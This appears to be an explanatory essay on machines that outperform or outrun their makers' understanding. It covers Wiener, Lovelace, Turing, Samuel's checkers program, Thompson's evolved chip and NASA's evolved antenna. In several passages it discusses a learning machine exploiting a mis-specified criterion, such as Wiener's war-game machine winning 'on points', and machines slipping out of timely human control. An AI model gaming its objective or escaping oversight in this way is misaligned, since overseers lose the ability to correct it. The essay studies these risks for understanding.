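# Machines more capable than their makers: outperforming people and exceeding human understanding

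## What it means for a machine to be more capable than its maker

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His main evidence was an IBM program that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the man who wrote it.

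The word "transcend" covers two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a machine gets better results than people at some task, and the second is that people cannot understand how it does so. The first can be true without the second. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than the engineer who designed it, but the engineer can explain every operation inside it.

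Wiener thought a popular attitude toward machines was entirely wrong. Many people held that machines have no originality, because nothing comes out of them that somebody has not put in. They concluded that a machine made by people must always remain open to human interference. They were inferring who controls a machine from where its abilities come from.

### From speed to lost control

Machines perform a limited range of operations far faster and more precisely than people, so they can surpass people at a task without surpassing human intelligence. To *outperform* a person or group is to score better than they do on a *criterion*, which is a stated measure of success, such as the finishing time in a race. A calculator outperforms its designer at multiplication, but this does not show that it would outperform them at other tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence.

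Wiener then conceded that it may well be impossible in principle for people to build a machine whose behaviour they would never come to understand. To *understand* an output is to be able to say why it works and predict what would change if someone altered its parts. A bicycle mechanic who understands gears, for example, can say why the chain slips and what a larger sprocket would do. Something is *beyond understanding in principle* if no amount of time, notes, tools or teaching would enable people to understand it. A dog is in roughly that position with a bus timetable. Whether anything a machine does is beyond human understanding in this sense is an open question, and the argument does not depend on the answer.

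The argument depends on timing. "Sooner or later" may mean after the machine has finished its task, or years or generations later. *Delayed understanding* is understanding that people can reach only after the system has acted. A family has delayed understanding when they work out from the electricity bill that a faulty timer ran the heater every night last month. Wiener wrote that human criticism of the machine may in such cases be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

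The issue is *controllability*, people's ability to notice what a system is doing and change it in time to prevent an outcome they do not want. A driver who sees a wall and brakes has lost it if the car is already too close to stop. Wiener used a medical comparison to separate two ways of losing it. Paralysis takes away the power to move. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because the patient gets no information about where the limbs are. An off switch helps only with the equivalent of paralysis. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can stop the line on any day, but may still go bankrupt if unsold bottles pile up before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

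His remedy was for people's understanding of a machine to grow in step with its performance. A calculator meets this condition easily, because its designers understood the circuit before anyone switched it on. The condition is harder to meet once a machine revises its own rules, because the original program then explains less and less of what the machine does. The argument applies even to a machine no cleverer than people, provided it is fast and its operators don't fully know what it is doing.

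People can still use a machine they do not understand. *Verification* means establishing that an output meets a criterion. It can succeed without any understanding of why the output meets it, just as someone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how the lock works. *Search* means producing many candidates and keeping those that score well on a criterion, as someone does by trying every key on a ring. An *overseer* is the person or weaker system that judges and corrects a stronger one. The owner of a small firm is an overseer when she signs off accounts that only her accountant could have prepared.

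Wiener doubted that an overseer's position could be comfortable for long. He compared the overseer to a Roman who owned a clever Greek philosopher as a slave. The master wants both intelligence and obedience, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The comparison is only suggestive, because a slave has wishes of his own and Wiener's article gives no argument that a machine would.

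### Which maker

The checkers program was unusual in having a single programmer as its maker. A *maker* is whoever or whatever produced a system, which may be one designer, a team, the people whose data the system learned from, or another machine. Whether a machine outperforms its maker often depends on which of these counts as the maker.

Even on a single criterion, a machine can be more capable than some of its makers and less capable than others. A phone's route planner, judged by minutes to the destination, outperforms the programmer who wrote its routing code in every city that the programmer has never visited. It probably outperforms the rest of the team as well, unless one of them lives near the address. The drivers whose phones supplied the traffic data are harder to beat, because each knows a few streets very well, including things that the data miss, such as a school gate that blocks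 a road at half past three. If the maker is humanity at large, the fair comparison is with the best local taxi driver, who may well find a faster route.

"The people who supplied the data" can mean a typical driver, the best driver, or all the drivers working together. A planner could beat every driver across the whole city because each driver knows only part of it. But it would not outperform the group if the drivers had a map and enough time to pool what they know. People don't have that time while driving, so any claim that a machine does better should also state the time and tools the people were allowed.

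The maker can also be a whole trade, developed over centuries. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, imagined an observer who admires a fine ship, thinks its carpenter must be highly ingenious, and then finds "a stupid mechanic, who imitated others". Shipbuilding had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes and corrections. Hume was criticizing the theological argument that a well-made world must have an equally excellent designer, but his example also shows the difference between the carpenter and the trade as makers. The ship embodies far more skill than the carpenter has, though perhaps no more than the trade has. To outperform humanity in this widest sense, a machine would have to do better on some criterion than any person or group ever has.

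### What comes out and what went in

The idea that a product cannot exceed its source is much older than computers. In *Meditations III-IV*, René Descartes took it as evident that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself (an efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about). He concluded that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. In his examples, a stone can begin to exist only through something that contains everything in the stone, in the same or a higher form, and only something of an order at least as perfect as heat can heat a cold object. He used the principle to prove the existence of God, arguing that a finite mind has the idea of an infinite being and could not have produced that idea alone. Applied to engineering, the principle seems to imply that a machine cannot be better than its maker.

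Descartes' principle does not forbid a machine from being more capable than its maker, for two reasons. The first is that his scale measures degrees of being. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a substance has more than its properties do. Skill at checkers has no place on that scale, and a programmer and a computer are both finite things. The second reason is that the principle concerns the total cause. Critics at the time objected that a living fly seems nobler than sun, rain and earth, which people then believed produced flies. Descartes replied that if a fly has some perfection that these lack, then they are not its whole cause. By the same reasoning, the total cause of a learning program includes its programmer, its opponents, the games it has played and the speed of its hardware. The principle survives, but it rules out nothing in particular. Whenever a machine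 does better than its designer, a defender can look for a further cause to explain the difference, and Hume's ship suggests that there will usually be one.

Computer scientists still argue about a version of the idea that dates from 1843. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that was to take its instructions from punched cards. Ada Lovelace translated a French-language article on the Engine into English and, in her attached *Notes by the Translator*, warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do anything people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow analysis but not anticipate mathematical truths.

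Lovelace expected the Engine to be more accurate than people. Her example was the motion of the Moon, for which different astronomers had computed about 295 coefficients. They disagreed on whether fourteen of these were positive or negative, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. She also said that nobody need have worked out a problem before the Engine solved it, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. Eliminating nine unknowns from ten simple equations takes 330 repetitions of one short routine, and three cards would be enough to order them all. If someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form, the Engine might even compose elaborate pieces of music. Lovelace therefore accepted that the Engine could produce results no person had ever seen, but denied that it could supply the method.

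Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named this position "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and gave several replies, some stronger than others. He first argued that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to think the Engine could learn, but did not prove that it couldn't. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible.

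Turing answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. His question shows that a very strict standard of originality would exclude people too, though it leaves open whether machines meet a more reasonable one.

Turing then took up the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him. He explained that he calculated hastily, assuming for instance that two voltages were equal, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the result came in. He expected critics to reply that such surprises come from a creative act in the observer and reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that finding anything surprising takes the same creative act, whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.

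That may be so, but the critic has the stronger argument, because surprise depends on what an observer expected. A car that will not start is surprising, and so is a roll of six sixes. Unpredictability is also easy to produce. Turing himself described, for another purpose, a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Its output would baffle any onlooker for years, but nobody would call it original.

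Turing makes a better argument in the same passage. He traces the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that when a fact comes before a mind, all its consequences come with it. People who assume this will see no merit in working consequences out. Yet mathematicians rightly give credit for proving a theorem, even though it followed from its axioms before anyone proved it. In the same way, a program may determine what a machine will do while the programmer has no idea what that is. The objection gets much of its force from assuming that people know everything that follows from what they put into a machine.

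The strongest reply comes later in the paper, where Turing discussed machines that learn. He estimated that about sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years to write by hand a program that could hold its own in conversation. As a quicker way, he proposed writing a program like a child's mind and educating it. Much of what the machine could eventually do would then come from its education and other experience. He predicted that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict to some extent what the pupil would do.

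Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher or some other criterion, and gave a simple example of a search. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. They can try 51, then 52, and so on, or pick numbers at random, until one works. The answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Whoever sets up this search must know how to recognise the answer but doesn't need to know how to produce it.

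An output is original relative to a maker, and not merely surprising, if it meets a criterion the maker accepts and the maker knew neither the output nor the method behind it. Random digits are not original because they meet no criterion of interest, and a calculator's answers are not original because its designer supplied the method. A learning machine's output can be original, since its designer supplies a way of finding methods and the machine's experience determines which one it ends up with. Lovelace's remark is still literally true of such a machine, because the designer ordered the way of finding methods, but in this form it no longer limits how well the machine performs or how much of it the maker understands. Turing pointed out in a footnote that she never wrote that the Engine can do *only* what we know how to order, although her denial that it could anticipate truths suggests that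 limit.

In 1950 this was still a forecast. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that he had taught one child-machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a success. The checkers program gave Wiener a working case. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, he accepted that the designer had built the machine's unexpected intelligence into it "in one sense". But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits, and that if he had, he should have beaten it easily. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, had already rejected this way of talking in a reply in *Science*, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces in part. Wiener's inference also has a gap, because losing to a machine shows that it outperforms you but doesn't by itself show that you failed to understand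 it. A calculator's designer knows exactly how it will proceed and still loses every race against it.

### Winning on points

In the examples so far, the criterion for success has been easy to set, such as the right product or the shorter journey. Wiener also gave an early warning of what happens when the criterion is wrong. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The machine would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, and people write the rules that decide who wins those games. If the rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares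 about, including its survival.

The example is a thought experiment, and Wiener gave no figures for how often rules and wishes differ, but its logic is sound. The machine in the story has no defect. It outperforms every general on the criterion its makers wrote down, and the better it does this, the more thoroughly it exploits any difference between that criterion and what they meant. Wiener found the same pattern in old tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

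Wiener observed in the later book that a machine can learn a task only if there is some objective way to tell success from failure, so its makers cannot simply leave out the criterion. He contrasted checkers, where even a child can see who has won, with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. No one could learn to win that match, because winning has no meaning in it. War and business lie between the two. People can turn them into games with definite rules that a machine can learn to play, but how well the rules fit the real aim depends entirely on whoever wrote them. The popular attitude that Wiener attacked was right on this one point, because a machine that exceeds its makers in speed and skill will still reproduce their mistakes about what counts as winning.

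## A checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, studied machine learning in his spare time and did most of the detailed work on the program himself. Samuel (1959) claimed in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who programmed it in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time.

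Arthur Samuel picked checkers because its rules are simple and its goal is definite, but no known procedure guaranteed even a draw. He estimated that following every line of play to the end would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion moves a second. The program therefore had to estimate how good a position was without playing it out to the end of the game.

### How it chose a move

The program ran on an IBM 704 computer. It listed its legal moves, worked out the position each would produce, listed the opponent's replies, and so on. In the opening it looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It looked further when a capture or an exchange was possible, because a count of the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. It never looked more than twenty moves ahead. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

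It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines with a weighted sum:

S = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here P is the advantage in pieces, each f is another feature of the board, and each w is the weight of that feature. One feature compared how many squares each side could move to, and another compared how many exposed pieces each side had. A large positive weight made the program favor positions with more of a feature, and a negative weight made it avoid them.

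The program chose its moves on the assumption that the opponent would make the best reply. Suppose move A leads to a score of +9 or −4, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +3 or +2. The program plays B, because a sensible opponent would answer A with the reply worth −4. In this method, called minimaxing, the program works backwards from the end of every line of play, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

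### How it learned

Samuel tried two ways of improving this play. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from its games on magnetic tape, along with the scores that look-ahead had given them. Suppose the program always looked three moves ahead. If the last position it reached was already on the tape, the stored score reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It stored the improved score too, so in a later game it could in effect look nine moves ahead.

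A program that learns this way also needs a way to make progress toward a win. With two kings against one, almost any move keeps the win available, so a program that checks only for a win may never finish the game. Samuel shrank each score slightly for every move it lay in the future, so the program chose a quick win over a slow one and a slow loss over a quick one. Several of his early learning experiments had failed because the program lacked this sense of direction.

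The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions. It helped the program play openings very well and recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but the program's middle game did not improve much. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice, and estimated that a real improvement in the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions.

His other method, learning by generalization, changed the weights. The program had no standard of good play except the scoring system it was improving. Samuel relied on scores being more trustworthy after look-ahead, because by then some of the threats on the board have turned into captured pieces. Suppose the program scores a position at +2, both sides move, and looking ahead from the new position gives +7. The earlier score was probably too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour should get more weight,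 and those that had counted against it should get less. For each feature, the program kept a running record of how well the sign of its contribution matched the sign of these errors. It reset the weights from that record and reversed the sign of any feature whose record turned negative.

To get enough games, Samuel had the program play itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, a method that Go programs later used to reach a superhuman level. Alpha revised its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed for each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel intended this drastic change to help when every small change to Alpha's weights made its play worse, even though a very different set would be much better.

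### What Samuel supplied and what the program found

Samuel supplied the rules, the look-ahead procedure, the method for revising weights and a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He also set the value of pieces, with two kings worth three ordinary men, and made the program favor having more pieces than its opponent. Learning could not change this preference, because it defined the task. Samuel noted that if the preference were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

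Samuel deliberately withheld standard openings and other expert advice. He also left the program to determine which features mattered, how much weight to give each, and whether each was good or bad, so the finished weights were not a copy of his own beliefs about checkers. A feature that kept ranking last went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the one at the top took its place. After 42 games in his second series of tests, the program had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The largest weight was negative and belonged to a feature that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. About a third of the way through, the adjustments had shown that many features had started with the wrong sign.

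The program could not invent features. Samuel wanted it to but had no satisfactory method, and eight years later he wrote that the goal was as far off as ever. He had taken some features on his list loosely from checkers lore and come across others more or less by accident. He thought nobody knew enough about the game to draw up a list without gaps or overlaps.

Samuel could not have said beforehand which weights the program would settle on, but he could print the leading ones at any time, and he could often explain a failure well enough to fix it. When he saw that bad play by opponents was misleading the program, for example, he made it respond less strongly to results that were better than expected than to results that were worse. His understanding came after the fact, but only shortly after, and if learning went wrong he could restore an earlier state by hand.

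### How well it played

The evidence that the program outplayed Samuel is weaker than the program's fame suggests. Samuel published results from games between Alpha and Beta and the opinions of people who played the machine, but no score for a match against himself. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The play was extremely poor in the first seven games, but around games 15 to 21 some fairly good amateurs who played the machine were calling it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made the learning more stable, and in the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

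These scores compare the program only with another version of itself, and Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. His claim is still easy to believe, because *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player".

The program that learned by generalization played a good middle game but opened weakly. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a double corner. Wiener also noticed the clumsy endings. He blamed them on using one strategy for the whole game, when an almost empty board calls for manoeuvre more than attack, and suggested working out a separate policy for that stage. Samuel later split the game into phases, each with its own weights, and reported some improvement, so Wiener, an outsider, had understood the program well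 enough to explain this weakness and suggest a useful change.

The program's most famous result was a 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. *Arthur Samuel*, an obituary by Samuel's colleagues McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), described Nealey as the state champion and number four in the nation. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook took the world title in 1994. According to Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognized master had ever won that event. Chinook's analysis showed that the game was a draw until Nealey removed the last piece guarding his back row, which let the machine get a king without giving anything up. Samuel's program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

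Nealey won a rematch by mail, with one win and five draws. Accounts of the program's games against the world's best players differ, but it won none in either account. Samuel wrote that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won four games by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer wrote that in 1966 the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

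By then the program was learning from about 250,000 positions in published games between masters. In 1977 an old version played a newer program from Duke University, whose developers had built in as much human knowledge of checkers as they could. The Duke program seemed to be ahead in both games when time ran out. Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about the two approaches, partly because a bad early move had spoiled one of the games. He added that neither program had yet beaten the very best human players.

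Judged by winning at checkers, the program outperformed one of its makers, Samuel, who wrote the code. It did not outperform the top players he consulted about features or the masters whose games it later learned from. Those players could beat the machine, but most of them could not put into words how they did it.

### Choosing the thing that does the choosing

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He returned to the question in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he argued that producing candidate answers to a problem is easy and that solving it is a matter of selecting among them. By his calculation, molecules colliding at random in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They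 spell out false equations just as readily, and a mathematician's skill lies in rejecting those.

A designer can use a small act of selection to set up something that does most of the selecting, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve that then removes the stones. A critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer, overlooks this. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who insists that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running, because he spends a little energy moving coal into a furnace and the coal releases far more. This does not violate the conservation of energy, because the extra energy was already in the coal.

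Ashby measured selection in bits. Picking one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂N bits, the number of times you would have to halve the set to get down to one. In his example, a man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green, a selection of log₂2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The employer's 1-bit selection has therefore led to a 15.6-bit selection by his secretary.

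The example shows that a small choice can control a large one, but not that the secretary is cleverer than her employer. Bits measure how many alternatives someone has ruled out, not how hard that was. Somebody else had also compiled the directory and put it in alphabetical order for her. By opening it in the middle and discarding the wrong half each time, she needs at most 16 steps. If the entries were in random order, she would have to read about 25,000 of them on average.

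The same difference decides whether a machine can finish its search. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which could take any of 100 values. If only complete combinations can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try. Testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if each component can be tested separately, only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials are needed, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

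Most real problems lie between these extremes, and Ashby had only general reasons to hope that they lie near the easy end. He thought that the parts of an economy are often independent of each other for a time, and that small changes in nature usually have small effects. He thought chess was unusual because moving a rook by one square can greatly change the value of a position.

Samuel's later work measured how much accuracy is lost by scoring features separately when they interact. The weighted sum gives a strong centre the same credit whatever the state of the back row. By 1967 Samuel had an alternative, signature tables. He divided 27 features into nine groups of three and gave every combination within a group its own learned value, then combined the groups in further tables. He trained both methods on the same master games and tested how they ranked the available moves with almost no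 look-ahead. The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 positions, when it rated 63% of the alternatives below the move in the book. The tables kept improving for much longer and reached 74%. They needed about 1,700 entries for each phase of the game. A single table for all the combinations of the 27 features would have needed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, so the method worked only because Samuel could guess which features belonged together.

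### Where the information comes from

Ashby illustrated automatic selection with his homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a needle. It was designed to make all four needles settle in the central position. Whenever they did not, the machine changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until one worked. Ashby had not foreseen which combination that would be. He answered the objection that he had supplied the variety himself by saying that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table.

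Two American engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that random variation adds no information. They were right in the sense that a noisy tube produces an endless supply of bits, none of which indicates which connections will steady the needles. Similarly, someone who picks a key at random learns whether it fits a lock only by trying it.

If the objection is sound, Ashby has to give up any suggestion that the machine's extra ability comes from noise. He can keep the rest of his argument, because the ability comes from feedback on results. The homeostat got this feedback from its needles, which showed whether each trial had failed. An editor's introduction to the reprinted papers, in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, also gives this as the conclusion of the 1952 paper. A machine can come to show more design than its designer put in if it can use information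 from its own experience, and its true designer is then the explicit designer together with the environment.

Samuel's program is a cleaner example than the homeostat because the learning he described did not depend on noise. The program took new features from the reserve list in a fixed order and changed its weights in response to errors in its scores. About twenty moves in each game led to a correction.

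Self-play complicates this answer because no outsider tells the program anything when Alpha plays Beta, so it is hard to see what its environment is. The rules of checkers already determine which weights win more often, although nobody knew the result until the machine had played the games. In the strict sense of information theory, the program received no new information. It improved by working out the consequences of the rules, and Turing had said that people wrongly imagine they grasp such consequences all at once.

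### Samuel's reply to Wiener

In September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, Samuel answered it in the same journal. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as adding that, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had set out to refute this view, and his best counterexample was Samuel's own checkers program.

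If the sentence is about skill, it contradicts Samuel's own results. He did not put in the final weights, and the program had to reverse many of the signs it started with. He had also announced that such a program could learn to play better than its author. The sentence is true of skill only if, as with Lovelace's remark, whatever the learning method produces counts as something the programmer put in.

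The rest of his reply suggests that he meant something else. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are those "of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules that the programmer also specified. His program fits this description. It played for an advantage in pieces because he programmed it to, and it would have given pieces away just as consistently if he had reversed one sign in the program.

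Wiener and Samuel both said that the program beat its author, so they agreed about its capability. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, later called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years after that, in comments on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

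Samuel and Wiener also disagreed less about machine will than Samuel's tone suggests. The early paper, from 1952, said the danger of machines lay in their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and not in any independent will. Samuel quoted this remark and called it still valid. Wiener's 1960 article did discuss machines dominating people, but apart from the clever slave, its main examples don't require machines to have a will. The bottle factory, for instance, bankrupts its owner by following its instructions exactly.

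The remaining disagreement is about control, specifically over what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. Samuel found them reassuring because they can all be traced back to the programmer, while Wiener worried that the programmer may discover them too late to intervene. Wiener's argument is stronger, because a programmer can write an instruction without foreseeing its consequences. But he went too far in citing the checkers program as a machine that had already escaped its maker's fully effective control. Samuel could read its weights between games and restore an earlier set by hand, and the worst an unforeseen plan could do was lose a game of checkers.

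## Circuits and antennas that no engineer designed

Samuel could print his program's weights, and he had defined the board feature that each weight applied to. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a complete wiring diagram of a circuit that nobody had designed, but he could not explain how it worked. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search that produced the circuit, which tested every candidate on a real chip.

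### A chip that told two tones apart

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a computer can rewire at any time by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell performs a simple logical operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings.

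The circuit's input was a voltage that switched between high and low either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. Its output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one rate and 0 volts for the other. The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done that way. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while each wave lasts roughly 100,000 times as long.

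Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip in turn, scored the resulting circuit and then produced a new generation of 50. It kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string likely to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70% of cases the program cut two parents at the same point and joined the first part of one to the second part of the other. It also flipped an average of 2.7 random bits per string.

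To score a circuit, the equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

|k₁A − k₂B|

where A is the total for the slow tone, B is the total for the fast one, and k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. A circuit therefore scored well if its output was high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round. Thompson needed the constants because the measuring instrument gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit merely copied its input to its output. When he set both constants to 1, the search got stuck on these useless circuits. He adjusted them until copying scored zero.

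Thompson had also tried a stricter score, which checked only whether the output counted as high or low, and the search failed. Ashby had calculated that a search is hopeless if it can test only complete solutions, and Thompson's search likewise needed a score that rewarded small improvements. The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 650 the output mostly stayed high for the slow tone, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. The tests took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

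Thompson supplied the task, the score and the search procedure, but not the design. He had no engineer's circuit to compare the result with, so it is less clear whether it outperformed what a human engineer could design. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a person would need, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

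### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first tried to understand the circuit by tracing every connection that led to the output, which narrowed the circuit to about half the cells. He then had a program pick cells at random and fix each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, undoing the change if performance fell. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them were not on any path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused small faults, such as stray pulses. Fixing another made the circuit perform much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything.

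He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Human designers try to prevent such effects by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can influence each other, and using a clock to give every signal time to settle to 0 or 1. These rules make a circuit simple enough for a person to design on paper. The search followed no such rules, so any physical effect that raised the score could become part of the design.

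The circuit also depended on its temperature and on the piece of silicon it ran on. The chip had stayed within five degrees of 31.2°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the same design into another corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it worked less well on a second chip of the same type. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there.

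The finished circuit also worked on some tones that the search had not used. The search had used only two, but at the usual temperature the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every tone measured above 4,500 cycles a second and a steady 0 volts for every one measured below 1,600.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in much more detail. They found that whenever the input went high, all the feedback loops settled within about 20 nanoseconds and then stayed constant. The input remained high for 500,000 nanoseconds with the slow tone and 50,000 with the fast one. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output was correct for the length of the pulse. Something had kept a record of that length even though, as far as they could tell, the circuit was inactive after the loops settled.

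They measured the power consumption, brought internal signals out to the chip's pins and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no hidden activity. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that stray capacitance, an unintended ability to store charge, let charge slowly build up or drain away during each pulse.

They could explain most of the rest. After each pulse, one part of the circuit oscillated in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and two other parts turned this small difference into a steady output. The mysterious cells lay on or beside signal paths where timing was critical, and changing the delays on those paths in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. This understanding came late and is incomplete. The missing piece is probably an ordinary electrical effect that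 nobody has managed to measure, and nothing suggests that it is beyond understanding in principle.

### An antenna for three satellites

Unlike Thompson's work, the antenna search for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission allows a comparison with a human design. The mission's three small satellites needed antennas to communicate with the ground. The one a contractor designed by hand was a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. A team led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center used genetic algorithms to look for a better one. According to Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004) in *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*, the hardest part of the specification was combining a wide beam with a wide range of frequencies. The waves also had to be circularly polarized, with their electric field rotating as they travel.

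The team ran two algorithms, which described and scored the antenna's shape differently, and built the best design from each. Each satellite carried one antenna on top and one underneath, so the engineers measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft. A pair of the contractor's helical antennas had an efficiency of 38%. Replacing one of them with an evolved antenna raised the efficiency to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%.

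On that criterion the search clearly outperformed the contractor. But the team compared the evolved antennas with only one hand-made design, so an engineer might still have matched them.

An antenna that performed well on the mock-up still had to pass flight-qualification testing before launch. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues reported that one evolved prototype was going through this testing. During that stage the requirements changed because a different launch vehicle would put the satellites into a much lower orbit, as Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explained in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*. Within a month the team had evolved two new antennas and built prototypes. The NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the changes to the algorithms as minimal. The satellites were launched on 22 March 2006.

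The old antennas still worked and met their specification, but the specification no longer described the mission, and the search could not detect this. People had to notice the problem and change the criterion. The search then quickly found new designs.

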